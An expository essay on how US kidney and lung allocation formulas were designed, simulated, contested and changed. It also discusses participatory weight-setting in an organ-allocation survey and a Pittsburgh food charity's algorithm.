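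The committee held a second forum in St Louis in January 2009 and later abandoned LYFT. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) gives complexity as the official reason. A patient's priority could change greatly from one kidney to the next, so hospitals would not know whom to keep ready for surgery. Grawe and other patients had helped defeat the pure formula, but this practical complaint from hospitals weighed heavily against what remained of it.

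### Matching by age

People at the St Louis forum suggested age matching as a simpler option. In February 2011 the committee published a plan to rank kidneys by how long they were likely to last and patients by how long they were likely to live after a transplant. It would offer the top 20% of kidneys first to the top 20% of patients, and the other 80% first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age.

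Robinson describes this plan as keeping everyone's chance of getting a kidney roughly the same and changing only which kidney each person got. But the official forecast in *Kidney Appendix C* has the share of kidneys going to people aged 18 to 34 rising from 11% to 18%, while the share falls from 41% to 35% for those aged 50 to 64 and from 16% to 11% for those over 65.

Whether that was a loss or a correction depends on the starting point. American Medical News (2011) reported that people aged 18 to 34 received 30% of kidneys in 1990 and 13% in 2009. Alan Leichtman, a Michigan physician who supported survival matching, told the paper that the existing system was wasting "hundreds of thousands of potential years of life".

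The American Society of Nephrology (ASN), which represents kidney specialists, raised a more exact objection. It accepted that the survival models could distinguish between patients with very different prospects, but said they could not reliably rank patients with similar prospects. It objected that a sharp line at 20% would give two nearly identical people quite different opportunities, but the committee kept the line.

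Age matching was dropped for a legal reason. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) explains that the Age Discrimination Act applies to programmes that receive federal money, and that the plan used age openly. KFF Health News' *Kidney Sharing System May Change To Better Accomodate Older Patients* reports that the committee's chair, John Friedewald, said the Justice Department had objected.

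This supports the argument that precision invites challenge, since lawyers could attack the 15-year band because anyone could read it. But LYFT would have moved far more kidneys away from older patients, and its use of age was harder to single out because age was one of many factors in a survival model. A designer could reasonably conclude that a controversial factor is best protected from challenge inside an index.

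### The rule that took effect in 2014

The 2012 proposal kept the matching of the top 20% and let waiting time decide most of the rest. Within each category of patients, a year of waiting earns one point. Patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys get extra points, as do past organ donors. The survival estimate uses only age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant.

Age still strongly affects that estimate. In June 2013 Friedewald (2013) showed the board slides, with the same title as the proposal, that broke down who would qualify for the top group. It would include 96.7% of listed patients aged 18 to 25, 10.1% of those aged 46 to 55, and nobody over 55. The age of 55 appears nowhere in the rule, but people older than that get no priority for the best fifth of kidneys. Friedewald had already assured the board, in *Kidney Transplantation Committee Update* (2011),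 that this kind of matching would withstand legal scrutiny.

The slides also compared the main options the committee had simulated. Under the rule in force in 2009, about 57% of transplants went to people aged 50 or over.

| Option | Projected gain in life years, per year | Transplants to people aged 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing of kidneys | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
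| Top 20% matching, then age matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching alone | 14,044 | 45% |
| Top 20% matching alone (the final proposal) | 8,380 | 52% |

The final proposal gave up about two-thirds of the gain projected under LYFT. In return, assuming about 10,600 transplants a year, people over 50 would keep roughly 2,400 that would have gone to younger patients under LYFT. Few public bodies state a trade-off between efficiency and fairness so plainly, and a board member can form a view on it without statistical training.

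The first column is harder to interpret. Friedewald's 2011 update also gives 15,223 for the age-matching plan, but as the change in the total years that recipients live after a transplant. The gain in "extra years", which allows for the time they would have lived on dialysis anyway, was 5,112. A similar difference in counting may explain why the Dallas audience heard that LYFT would add 11,457 years, less than half the number in the table. The simulation made the options comparable, but someone still had to choose which measure of the gain to present.

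The change to when waiting time began mattered most for race. Under the old rule, an adult's waiting time started only when a hospital added them to the list. People with good medical care joined early, while those without it often joined after years of dialysis that did not count. The new rule counts waiting time from the first day of dialysis, however late the patient joins the list.

Eight comments opposed this change. Some critics wanted to cap the credit, and others feared that doctors would refer patients later. The network's Minority Affairs Committee strongly supported the change. The kidney committee concluded that a cap would disproportionately harm minority patients, and left the proposal as it was. The committee also left the survival estimate unchanged after receiving 16 comments on it, some of which questioned the use of age. Comments did alter narrower points, such as which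 kidneys require a patient's special consent. The forums in Dallas and St Louis had more influence than the formal comment period, which was open to every citizen but came after the committee had settled the largest questions.

The new rule took effect on 4 December 2014. Robinson reports that the racial gap in patients' monthly chance of a transplant then narrowed greatly. The new way of counting time probably caused much of this change, though the same reform also helped patients with blood type B, many of whom belong to minorities. The improvement applies only to people already on the list. Regulators can close a transplant centre whose patients do badly, so surgeons have a reason not to list someone who lacks transport or help at home.

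Another racial disparity came from the formula used to estimate kidney function, which used to include race. Patients can start to accumulate waiting time before dialysis if a test shows that their kidney function is low enough. In January 2023 the network adjusted the waiting time of the patients affected. OPTN/SRTR data for 2024 show that transplant rates from deceased donors rose most among Black patients. Matching of the top 20% remains in force. In July 2025 the committee was again considering whether to extend it, according to OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025).

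### The zones on the map

Robinson thought he had finished the story when he came across a lawsuit about lungs. The network divided the country into donation service areas and usually offered an organ first to patients in the donor's area. Miriam Holman, a patient in New York City, urgently needed a lung, but one from a donor just across the border in New Jersey could go to a less urgent patient elsewhere in that state. She sued in November 2017, and within days the case forced the network to replace the lung zones with circles around each donor's hospital.

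Kidney allocation used the same zones. SRTR had compared factors that should not affect a patient's chance of getting a kidney, including education and ethnicity, and found that the donation service area made the largest difference. Median waits for a kidney differed more than twofold between groups of states. Yet Robinson read thousands of pages from the ten-year debate and found hardly any discussion of geography. People argued instead about the balance between total benefit and equal chances, which the committee could adjust, with a new chart for each setting. He concludes that algorithms direct our moral attention.

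The documents support a slightly different reading, in which people knew about the zones and the mathematics did not hide them. The committee named geography as a source of unequal access in 2008 and again in 2012, and in 2008 it said that its proposal would not solve the problem. It had also simulated national sharing, as the top row of the board's table shows. A week after the Dallas forum, the President's Council on Bioethics debated geography and age in the same session. In the transcript, *The Ethics of Organ Allocation* (2007), Rebecca Dresser argues that living in the same region as a donor should not count, while Gilbert Meilaender defends some loyalty to place. But the committee never proposed removing the zones, and Robinson himself says that nobody had the political will.

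The court's victory was quick for lungs, but kidney allocation took longer to change. *Eliminate the Use of DSAs and Regions in Kidney and Pancreas Distribution* (Castro and Fox, 2019) set out the options for kidneys more than a year after Holman sued. The board approved fixed circles that December. A group of hospitals then asked the health secretary to stop the change, and the old kidney zones were still in use when the secretary replied in February 2021 (HHS, 2021). The circles eventually replaced them.

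### Formula, simulation or institution

Publishing a formula did little by itself. The network had also published the old rule in great detail, but Robinson found it so intricate that a quarter of it filled a slide. He had to talk with insiders before he could begin to understand the documents. The 2008 score was also hard to understand, and Grawe could not have worked out his own prospects from an expression such as 0.8 × (1 − *D*).

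But involving the public without a formula has worked badly in the same field. In the early 1960s the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner had four dialysis machines and far more patients than he could treat. Doctors decided who was medically eligible, and a committee of local laypeople, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, chose which of those patients to save. The committee seems to have preferred male breadwinners with families. When the public found out, many people objected that it had no clear rules, and it closed.

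The committee had to say exactly what it wanted to maximise, because an analyst cannot simulate "the best use of donated organs". SRTR could then simulate how a formula would affect patients and show who would gain and who would lose. Everyone argued from the same forecasts, and patients did not have to hire their own statisticians. Robinson warns that numbers can act as a "moral anesthetic", because "Alice has more allocation points" sounds less cruel than a decision to let Bob wait. The age chart in Dallas instead made people more aware of the moral choice.

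Grawe's objection counted because an institution had invited it while the rule was still a draft and had a duty to consider it. Some of the conditions would be hard to reproduce. Dialysis patients spend about 12 hours a week in treatment, and some activists found that their own doctors were helping to make the policy. The system also depends on voluntary donors, so officials have to keep the public's trust. Robinson notes that even here, the people who can attend meetings tend to have more money and better care than those who can't. He thinks years of discussion changed what participants considered reasonable, but he also says they were "worn down" until they accepted a compromise, so an observer would have trouble telling whether they had been persuaded or were exhausted.

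Of the three, the simulation probably did most to let laypeople take part, and the institution did most to make their views count. Both needed the explicit objective, which would have achieved little alone. None of the three was enough to change the zones, even though the rule spelled them out, the registry measured them and the committee could simulate them. It took legal action by a patient to change them.

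## Asking people to set the weights in a kidney survey and a food charity

At the Dallas forum, patients could object to a formula, but the committee had chosen every number in it. When the transplant network set out to redesign kidney allocation again, it invited patients, doctors and anyone else with an interest to help choose the numbers. A food charity in Pittsburgh went further and let the people involved build their own formulas.

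The network's plan, known as continuous distribution, would replace the categories of the 2014 rule with a single score for each patient. Because categories have hard cutoffs, a patient just inside a circle around the donor's hospital can rank ahead of someone just outside it. The new score would instead give patients points for every factor, such as waiting time or distance, according to its weight. Alcorn, a policy strategist at UNOS, explains in *Prioritizing Organ Transplant Allocation using AHP* that the network used a method called the analytic hierarchy process to learn how people would balance its competing goals.

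### From pairs of patients to a set of weights

In an analytic hierarchy process, participants compare two options at a time instead of stating weights. They say which option matters more and rate the difference from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important). In the kidney exercise, each option was a patient. Staff thought people would find it easier to choose between a child and a past organ donor than between two abstract goals, according to the January minutes from OPTN (2022). Participants had to assume that the two patients were otherwise alike.

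In an invented example of how comparisons become weights, a participant compares three patients: one who urgently needs a kidney, one who has waited many years, and one who lives near the donor's hospital. She rates urgency as twice as important as a long wait, and rates both as four times as important as nearness. Each number in the table gives the importance of the row relative to the column, so the lower half contains the reciprocals of her answers.

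| | Urgent | Long wait | Nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Long wait | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| Nearby | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The standard method calculates the table's principal eigenvector, the set of weights whose proportions stay the same when multiplied by the table. *Use of the Analytic Hierarchy Process for Medication Decision-Making*, a study of diabetes treatment, uses this method. With three factors, a shortcut gives the same answer by multiplying the numbers in each row, taking the cube root of each product, and dividing each root by the sum of all three.

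- Urgent: 1 × 2 × 4 = 8, with a cube root of 2.00 and a weight of 55%
- Long wait: 1/2 × 1 × 4 = 2, with a cube root of 1.26 and a weight of 34%
- Nearby: 1/4 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/16, with a cube root of 0.40 and a weight of 11%

Her answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency matters twice as much as a long wait, and a long wait four times as much as nearness, then urgency should matter eight times as much as nearness, but she said four. The calculation spreads this inconsistency across all the weights. Analysts usually measure it with a consistency ratio and tend to accept anything below 0.10. The ratio here is about 0.05.

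Suppose that Ines needs a kidney urgently but lives far away and has only just joined the list, while Omar has waited the longest and lives nearby. Ines scores 0.55 and Omar scores 0.34 + 0.11, or 0.45. If the participant had changed one answer slightly, rating urgency and a long wait as equally important, the weights would have been 44%, 44% and 11%, and Omar would have come first by 0.56 to 0.44. In the real exercise, participants received a chart of their own priorities at the end, but it did not show which patients would gain or lose.

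### Who answered, and what they preferred

*Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports the results of the exercise, which was open online from 27 January to 23 March 2022 and had 431 participants. They compared eight kinds of patient, which makes 28 pairs. Besides the three in the example, there were children, past living donors, people whose immune systems would reject most kidneys, people likely to live long enough to get full use of a long-lasting kidney, and liver recipients whose kidneys had later failed. "Urgent" meant a patient who could no longer receive dialysis.

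Professionals at transplant hospitals made up 65% of participants. Other medical, transplant or research professionals made up 11%, staff of the organisations that recover organs from donors 8%, and staff of tissue-matching laboratories 6%. The patient group made up 10%, and the general public and others 1%, or about four people. Most of the patient group had already received a transplant or were relatives of someone who had, so very few participants were waiting for a kidney.

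Medical urgency ranked first and living near the donor's hospital ranked last. Most of the other comparisons produced a winner, though often by a modest margin. Participants put a hard-to-match patient ahead of a child, and were split between a child and a past living donor. They also preferred a patient likely to get long use from the kidney to one who had waited 10 to 15 years. This is striking given what happened to the life-years formula. Patients at the Dallas forum had defended themselves against that kind of preference, but most of the people who expressed it in 2022 were professionals.

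Larkin presents the overall weights in two ways. In one, every participant counts equally, so the result leans towards the views of hospital professionals. In the other, each of the six groups counts for a sixth, which raises the patients' share from 10% to about 17% and cuts the hospital professionals' share from 65% to about 17%. It also gives the group of about four members of the public and others as much influence as some 280 hospital professionals, so each of the four counts roughly 65 times as much as one professional. Equal weighting stops the largest group from dominating, but four volunteers still aren't representative of the country. Choosing between the two averages is itself a decision about how much weight to give each person's views.

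Larkin tells the committee that the exercise "is not a public opinion survey" and that members should read the comments alongside the ratings. People chose whether to take part, and many heard about the exercise at the network's own meetings. Four days after the exercise opened, staff changed the description of the "nearby" patient to make clear that the other patient lived a very long flight away. The October minutes from OPTN (2022) record public complaints that some groups were under-represented.

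People used the comments to make points that they could not express on a scale from 1 to 9. Several said that their answer depended on the kidney. They would send a good one across the country to a child, but would keep a fragile one close to the donor because it deteriorates on the journey. This condition turned out to be among the most useful things anyone said. One person wanted the network to "fix the transportation logistics" so that distance would matter less. Another thought doctors could too easily exaggerate urgency.

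### What the committee did with the answers

Staff had told the committee in January that the results were "purely advisory". Committee members would repeat the exercise after seeing the community's answers, and federal law would still govern the policy. In April staff combined the community's results with the committee's and proposed draft weights to a joint working group on kidneys and pancreases. The April minutes from OPTN (2022) record the draft and two changes.

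| Factor | Draft weight | After the working group's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 15% | 15% |
| Children | 15% | 15% |
| Past living donors | 15% | 15% |
| Immune system that would reject most kidneys | 10% | 10% |
| Waiting time | 10% | 10% |
| Blood type | 10% | 5% |
| Matching long-lasting kidneys to long-lived patients | 5% | 5% |
| Tissue matching | 5% | 5% |
| Kidney failure after a liver transplant | 5% | 5% |
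| Nearness to the donor's hospital | 5% | 10% |

Both columns add up to 95%, with no explanation in the minutes for the missing 5%. Rounding to multiples of five removed most of the detail from the eigenvector calculation. Urgency had come first in the rankings but received the same weight as two other factors.

The working group lowered the weight for blood type because a separate rule would still screen patients by it. The group doubled the weight for nearness, which the community had ranked last, to match the kidney committee's own answers. The medical case for this was good, since kidneys that travel further are less likely to be used. But where the community and the committee disagreed, the committee prevailed, as staff had said it could.

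Other differences are harder to spot. Participants had preferred long use of the kidney to a long wait, yet the draft gave waiting time twice the weight of longevity matching. This may be partly because the committee divided "survival after transplant" into two factors, longevity and tissue matching, whose combined weight equals that of waiting time. It also divided "hard to match" into immune sensitivity and blood type. Participants had answered about one patient in each case, so a participant who wanted to check whether the committee had respected her answer would first have to decide which rows to add together.

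The effect of a weight also depends on its rating scale, the rule that turns a fact about a patient into a share of the available points. On the proposed scale for distance, a patient within 50 nautical miles of the donor's hospital would receive full points. The share would fall to 85% at 250 miles and 25% at 500, then decline slowly to zero at 5,181. Participants had compared a short drive with a very long flight, and the committee's scale would determine how many points patients at distances in between received.

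### Fifty thousand simulated policies

The committee sent its first set of kidney weights to SRTR, the registry that had simulated the life-years formula. Pancreas transplants had a separate exercise with its own factors and weights. SRTR also simulated those weights, along with a version designed to keep organs closer to the donor. According to the pancreas committee's November minutes (OPTN, 2022), this version greatly reduced travel with no major change in other outcomes. A survey participant who gives nearness a low weight is presumably trying to protect patients who live far away. In the simulation, those patients appeared to need less protection than the participant might suppose, at least for pancreases.

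Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then let committee members name the results they wanted and have a computer search for weights that would produce them, instead of choosing weights and waiting to see the results. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes the general method, which combines simulation, machine learning and optimisation to show how far one goal can improve before another suffers. In *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), including Larkin, say that policymakers' tools had advanced little since computer simulation arrived in 1995.

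At the October 2022 meeting, the MIT team set its program to minimise geographic differences in transplant rates. The constraints were that kidneys travel no further, no more patients die waiting, the overall transplant rate not fall, and differences between blood groups not grow. The program found weights that reduced geographic differences by about 20%. The team also showed a draft tool that displayed how 50,000 randomly generated policies performed on measures such as travel distance, deaths on the waiting list and transplants for children. A user could enter a set of weights and see where the resulting policy stood among the 50,000.

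These simulations showed a problem with asking people for weights. When children got a weight of about 10%, their simulated transplant rate could be high or fairly low, depending on the other nine weights. The other weights stopped mattering much only when the weight for children was 30% or more. So participants who wanted to help children could not know what effect a given weight would have without a simulation, and nor could anyone else. It makes more sense to ask people which results they want, since they can judge those directly.

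The choice of measures mattered here too. A committee member who remembered the life-years debate noticed that the draft tool did not show differences between age groups. An MIT researcher replied that the team had not deliberately left them out and could easily add them. An SRTR representative pointed out that waiting times and transplant rates would produce very different curves for geographic inequality. The tool also left out unused kidneys, because analysts found hospitals' decisions to turn down organs too hard to predict.

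That omission became important in September 2023, when the network's board ordered the committee to reduce the number of unused kidneys (Temple 2025, *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*). By then the committee had replaced the survey as its main guide with its own list of objectives, such as equal access for patients who are hard to match. SRTR reported in November 2024 that it could now simulate unused kidneys reasonably well. The committee was also considering "donor modifiers", which change the weights according to the kidney, so that a fragile one would go to someone nearby. Several participants had asked for this in their 2022 comments.

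On 1 July 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, told it to pause all new work on continuous distribution. HRSA wanted the network to deal first with allocation out of sequence, in which an organ goes to a patient ahead of others who rank higher on the list. The July minutes from OPTN (2025) record that committee members were frustrated, and that one argued the two projects could proceed together. HRSA's reasoning has some force, because even carefully chosen weights achieve little if organisations often depart from the order they set.

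The committee's minutes from November 2025 still listed the project as paused (OPTN, 2025). Proposals on out-of-sequence allocation were only conceptual when the board met in January (OPTN, 2026), and in March the board temporarily lost the ability to hold formal votes (OPTN, 2026). HRSA's *July 2026 update* (2026) announces a new contractor to support policy work but does not mention continuous distribution. More than four years after 431 people answered the survey, no kidney has been allocated on the basis of their answers.

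### A food charity where models vote

The food charity, 412 Food Rescue, collects surplus food from shops and other donors in Pittsburgh. Volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters, and a member of staff chooses which organisation gets each donation. A short trip suits the volunteer, but the neighbourhoods in greatest need may be further away. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations to design an algorithm for this choice.

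The researchers first interviewed people about which factors mattered. The list included travel time, local poverty and access to food, the size of the organisation, and how recently it had received a donation. Each participant then built a model of their own preferences. One way was to write a rule that gave points to each factor. The other was to compare pairs of possible recipients, much as in the kidney exercise, while a program inferred weights from the choices. Participants could see how each model worked and keep the one that represented them better.

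The kidney exercise merged everyone's answers into a single set of weights, whereas the charity's algorithm keeps the individual models separate. For every donation, each model ranks the possible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings using the Borda voting rule, which gives a recipient more points the higher it stands in each ranking. On average, participants said staff should have 46% of the voting power, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

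The Borda rule favours options that many voters find acceptable. The invented example below has three possible recipients, and for simplicity everyone in a group ranks them the same way. Each group gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third, multiplied by the group's voting power.

| Group and voting power | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 46 | Pantry | Shelter | School |
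| Recipient organisations, 24 | Shelter | School | Pantry |
| Volunteers, 19 | School | Shelter | Pantry |
| Donors, 11 | Shelter | Pantry | School |

The shelter wins with 135 points, against 103 for the pantry and 62 for the school. If only first choices counted, the pantry would win with 46% of the vote. So choosing the voting rule is another value judgement inside the system, and here the researchers made it.

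About two dozen people took part, and not all of them completed every stage. Those who built models were generally confident that the models reflected their beliefs. When the researchers applied the algorithm to past donations, it allocated more food to organisations in poorer areas with worse access to food than staff had allocated, without lengthening the average trip. Afterwards, participants had a better understanding of what algorithms do and a more favourable view of how the charity made decisions. By building models, staff also discovered that their choices had been inconsistent with one another's.

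These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group of people willing to give several hours to the project. The comparison with past donations also assumes that volunteers would have accepted the trips the algorithm chose. People who eat the food had no voting group of their own and relied mainly on the organisations that serve them to represent them. Staff still made the final decision on each delivery, using the algorithm's ranking as advice.

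### Understanding the rules and giving the same answer twice

Both projects assume that people understand what they are choosing. Travel time and poverty are easy to grasp, but formal fairness rules are harder. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) explained such rules to several hundred people online and tested whether they could apply them. One rule, demographic parity, requires an employer to hire the same share of applicants from each group. Other rules compare error rates, as in the bail example. People with more formal education understood the rules better, and those who understood a rule better tended to like it less.

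That last result is a problem for anyone who wants to put a fairness rule to a vote, since some supporters may have misread the rule. It also suggests that a public vote might favour rules that are easy to explain. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) instead inferred which rule best fitted people's judgements about particular cases. Demographic parity, the simplest rule, fitted best in both settings, predicting crime and predicting skin cancer. This remained true when the researchers explained the alternatives and made them easier to compare. Confusion is therefore not the only explanation, and people may prefer the simple rule, at least in those two settings.

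Another assumption is that people would give the same answers on a different day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. For controversial pairs, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the choice difficult. At that rate, a participant who repeated the 2022 exercise would change three to five of her 28 answers, though probably fewer, because some of those pairs were not controversial.

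Some of this instability does little harm. If 280 professionals change their answers at random, the changes largely cancel out in the average. Four members of the public are too few for that, so weighting the groups equally magnifies the noise in the group it is supposed to help. The charity's method is even more vulnerable to instability because it builds a separate model from each person's answers.

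People may also change their answers because they have reconsidered. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people to choose between two kidney patients at a time, over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated questions about 6% to 20% of the time. For several participants, the weights that best explained their choices also shifted noticeably, and models trained on their earlier answers became worse at predicting later ones. A designer can't easily tell whether someone changed an answer because they were tired or because they had reconsidered.

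A fixed set of weights may also misdescribe how people decide. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about similar choices. Some used shortcuts, and some lacked confidence in their answers because they wanted to know more about the patients. A program will still produce weights for these people, and the weights will look as definite as anyone else's. People who ask an AI system for help with their answers may also mistake its choices for their own, as many analysts did in the farming trial.

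### Adding up answers and deliberating

Deliberation usually means that people give reasons to one another and may change their minds as a result, but adding up answers requires neither. The participants in the kidney exercise worked alone, and a well-argued 7 counted as much as a careless one. Larkin expected the deliberation to happen in the committee, and hoped that the results would "stimulate the Kidney Committee's deliberations". The charity's participants had more chance to reflect, since they examined their own models and could revise them, but the final decision still came from a count.

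Asking people for their preferences also takes the options as given. Robertson and Salehi (2020) make this objection in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, using the example of algorithms that assign pupils to schools. A family can rank the schools on offer but cannot use the ranking to say that every neighbourhood should have a good one. Similarly, the kidney participant who wanted better transport could say so only in a comment box, though her proposal might have helped more patients than any change to the weight for distance.

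Counting people's answers still has some advantages. Confident speakers can dominate a meeting, while in a survey a shy patient's answers count as much as a famous surgeon's. A survey is also far quicker than the debate that led to the 2014 rule. The results can show that members of a group agree or disagree more than they thought.

The network's earlier exercise on lungs shows how the two can work together. Staff from organ recovery organisations ranked priority for past living donors first, while tissue-matching professionals ranked it last. An average would have put it somewhere in the middle. When network staff asked some of the outliers to explain, a few said they had rated it low because past donors rarely need a lung, not because they thought a donor who needed one should wait. Network staff rewrote the instructions before the kidney exercise opened.

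## Five disputed points in the lung allocation score, 2023 to 2026

While the kidney plan stalled, the network was using a similar score for lungs. The lung score took effect in March 2023 and gave 10% of its points for "placement efficiency", in practice how close the patient's hospital is to the donor's. Participants in the kidney survey had ranked this factor last. In November 2025 the network's board raised the factor's share to 15%, against the advice of its own lung committee. Because the network publishes its weights, patients who objected could say exactly which five points they wanted restored.

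### The score that took effect in 2023

The old lung rules had the same kind of hard cutoffs as the kidney rules. Valapour and colleagues simulated possible replacements in 2022 and noted that a patient 248 nautical miles from the donor ranked ahead of one at 252 who had a higher medical score. (All distances below are in nautical miles, each about 1.15 ordinary miles.) The replacement, which OPTN (2021) proposed to the board in December 2021, ranks everyone by a single number out of 100.

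Expected survival determines half of the score. Up to 25 points depend on how long the patient would live in the next year without a transplant, and up to 25 on how long they would live in the five years after one. Another 15 are for patients whose blood type, antibodies or height rule out many donors. "Patient access" accounts for 25, with 20 for patients who joined the list before turning 18 and 5 for past living donors. The last 10 depend on distance.

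As in the kidney plan, each factor has a rating scale as well as a weight. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score* gives the scale for urgency:

rating = (25^(1 − *d* ÷ 365) − 1) ÷ 24

Here *d* is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the coming year without a transplant. A patient with 200 days gets 14% of the urgency points, and one with 100 days gets 39%. A straight line would have given them 45% and 73%. The curve keeps most of the points for patients closest to death, and according to the guide, such shapes can rest on value judgements as well as data. Changing a scale can matter as much as changing a weight. In September 2023 the network changed the blood-type scale, but none of the weights, to improve access for patients with blood type O, who can accept lungs only from type O donors.

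The score achieved much of what its designers wanted. According to MDedge, waiting-list deaths fell by 36% to 47% in the 2022 simulation, with the largest falls where distance was given the least weight. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review from February 2026, describes early evidence of more transplants and fewer waiting-list deaths. It also describes longer journeys, although the 2021 proposal included a promise that fewer lungs would need a flight.

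### One new weight and one new curve

The board's change took effect on 7 May 2026. The network multiplied all the other weights by 85/90 to make room for five more distance points.

| Factor | Points from March 2023 | Points from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival while waiting | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 |
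| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 |
| Past living donor | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

No other factor lost more than 1.4 points, so the change looks modest. But the network also replaced the scale for distance. The formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), the paper that sets out the new rule, give these results:

| Distance between the hospitals | Old points (of 10) | New points (of 15) |
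|---|---|---|
| 200 miles | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| 400 miles | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| 700 miles | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 miles | 7.2 | 3.8 |

On the old scale, a patient 1,000 miles away scored only 1.5 points lower than one 200 miles away. The difference is now 9.2 points, because the new scale takes off 1.5 points for every 100 miles between 400 and 1,000. The new scale has the same shape as the draft scale for kidneys but covers longer distances.

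Two invented patients show how the order can flip. Vera's hospital is 1,000 miles from the donor's, and without a transplant she can expect to live 100 days of the next year. Noel's is 200 miles away, and he can expect 200 days. Both have blood type O, both could expect to live about four of the first five years after a transplant, and neither gets points for anything else.

| | Vera, old score | Noel, old score | Vera, new score | Noel, new score |
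|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival while waiting | 9.7 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| Survival after transplant | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Blood type | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Distance | 7.2 | 8.7 | 3.8 | 13.0 |
| Total | 41.9 | 37.1 | 36.6 | 39.8 |

Vera led by nearly five points under the old score and trails by more than three under the new one. If the board had changed only the weight, she would still lead by 3.7 points. If it had changed only the curve, she would lead by 0.2. The curve therefore had a larger effect than the weight, but the board's resolution states only that distance now counts for 15% and refers to "the approved rating scale" without describing it.

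### Lungs offered out of sequence

HRSA pressed for the change because of allocation out of sequence, which had also led it to pause the kidney plan. For each donor's lungs, staff at an organ procurement organisation, the body that recovers organs from donors, receive a ranked list of patients and must make offers in that order. Sometimes they skip patients and go to a hospital they expect to accept, for example when another hospital has turned the lungs down late and little time is left. One committee member thought some skipping was necessary to keep lungs from going to waste, but skipped patients lose an offer that their scores entitled them to.

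In October 2025 HRSA reported that out-of-sequence lung allocation had increased after the 2023 score took effect. About 15% of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024. HRSA's representatives told the committee that compliance had fallen where the score had changed allocation most, particularly in the Northeast and Midwest, but not in the West, where allocation had changed little. They said that out-of-sequence allocation across all organs had affected about 90% of waiting patients and was exposing the network to lawsuits whose costs took money away from patients.

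The theory behind the proposed remedy was that when distance hardly matters, the patients at the top of a list may be at many different hospitals, and staff may skip ahead to avoid dealing with them all. If nearness counted for more, fewer hospitals would appear near the top and the lungs would travel less far. The committee had first wanted to improve access further for patients with blood type O, but the board told it to simplify the logistics before making any blood type change, because skipping might stop such a change from working.

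Some committee members doubted the theory. Each hospital has an hour to answer the first notification and then half an hour for each of its patients, so one member calculated that getting through 20 patients could take at least 11 hours, however close the hospitals were. Skipping was also becoming less common without any new rule, and by November the national figures for lungs were approaching their pre-2023 level. The board worried that this improvement might last only while people knew they were being watched.

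### Three curves and two votes

On 7 November the board asked the committee for a proposal by the 20th. The minutes of 13 November from OPTN (2025) show the committee choosing three distance curves for researchers to simulate with different weights. It had the results four days later. Under the existing score, the first 25 patients on a typical list were at 16 different hospitals. The minutes of 17 November from OPTN (2025) compare the options:

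| Curve between 400 and 1,000 miles | Weight | Hospitals among the first 25 patients | Deaths while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 50% of the points | 18% | 14 | Stable |
| Falls to 25% | 15% | 14 | Slight rise, within the margin of error |
| Falls to 25%, with full points for the first 100 miles | 10% | 15 | More noticeable rise |

All three options shortened the typical journey by about 100 miles. Transplant rates for patients with blood type O barely changed, perhaps because these patients make up so much of the list. Children's transplant rates fell slightly under all three options, and least under the second. The shortest patients already had the lowest transplant rates, which might fall a little further. An SRTR representative pointed out that most of those affected are women, and that the disadvantages multiply for someone who is short and also has type O blood.

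The change was meant to improve compliance, but the simulations could not forecast whether it would. When a member asked about this, the answer was that the behaviour was too unpredictable to model. The number of hospitals near the top of the list and the length of the journey therefore served as proxies for how tempted staff would be to skip. The SRTR representative warned that more weight on distance might increase skipping, because hospitals would look for other ways to help the short and type O patients who had lost access.

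The forecasts for patients were also uncertain. The committee had no time to simulate a different urgency scale, and the researchers had not labelled hospitals as urban or rural, so the simulation could not show the effect on rural ones. A rise in deaths within the margin of error may be chance, or a real increase that the simulation was too imprecise to confirm. Because few patients die while waiting, the network would have trouble detecting a change in deaths quickly in practice. A count of deaths would also miss any patients who survived a longer wait but reached surgery much sicker.

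On 17 November, twelve members voted to leave the distance score alone while the network monitored the trend. The vice chair then asked which option they would pick if the board insisted on acting. Nine chose the second curve with a weight of 15%, and three abstained.

Three days later the board adopted the committee's fallback option as an emergency measure, by 30 votes to 2. According to the board's minutes (OPTN 2025), the committee was unanimously uncomfortable with a change, but the only committee vote they record is on the fallback. Naming a fallback probably protected some children from a worse version of the change, but it also let the board adopt a formula with expert support for a policy the experts had advised against.

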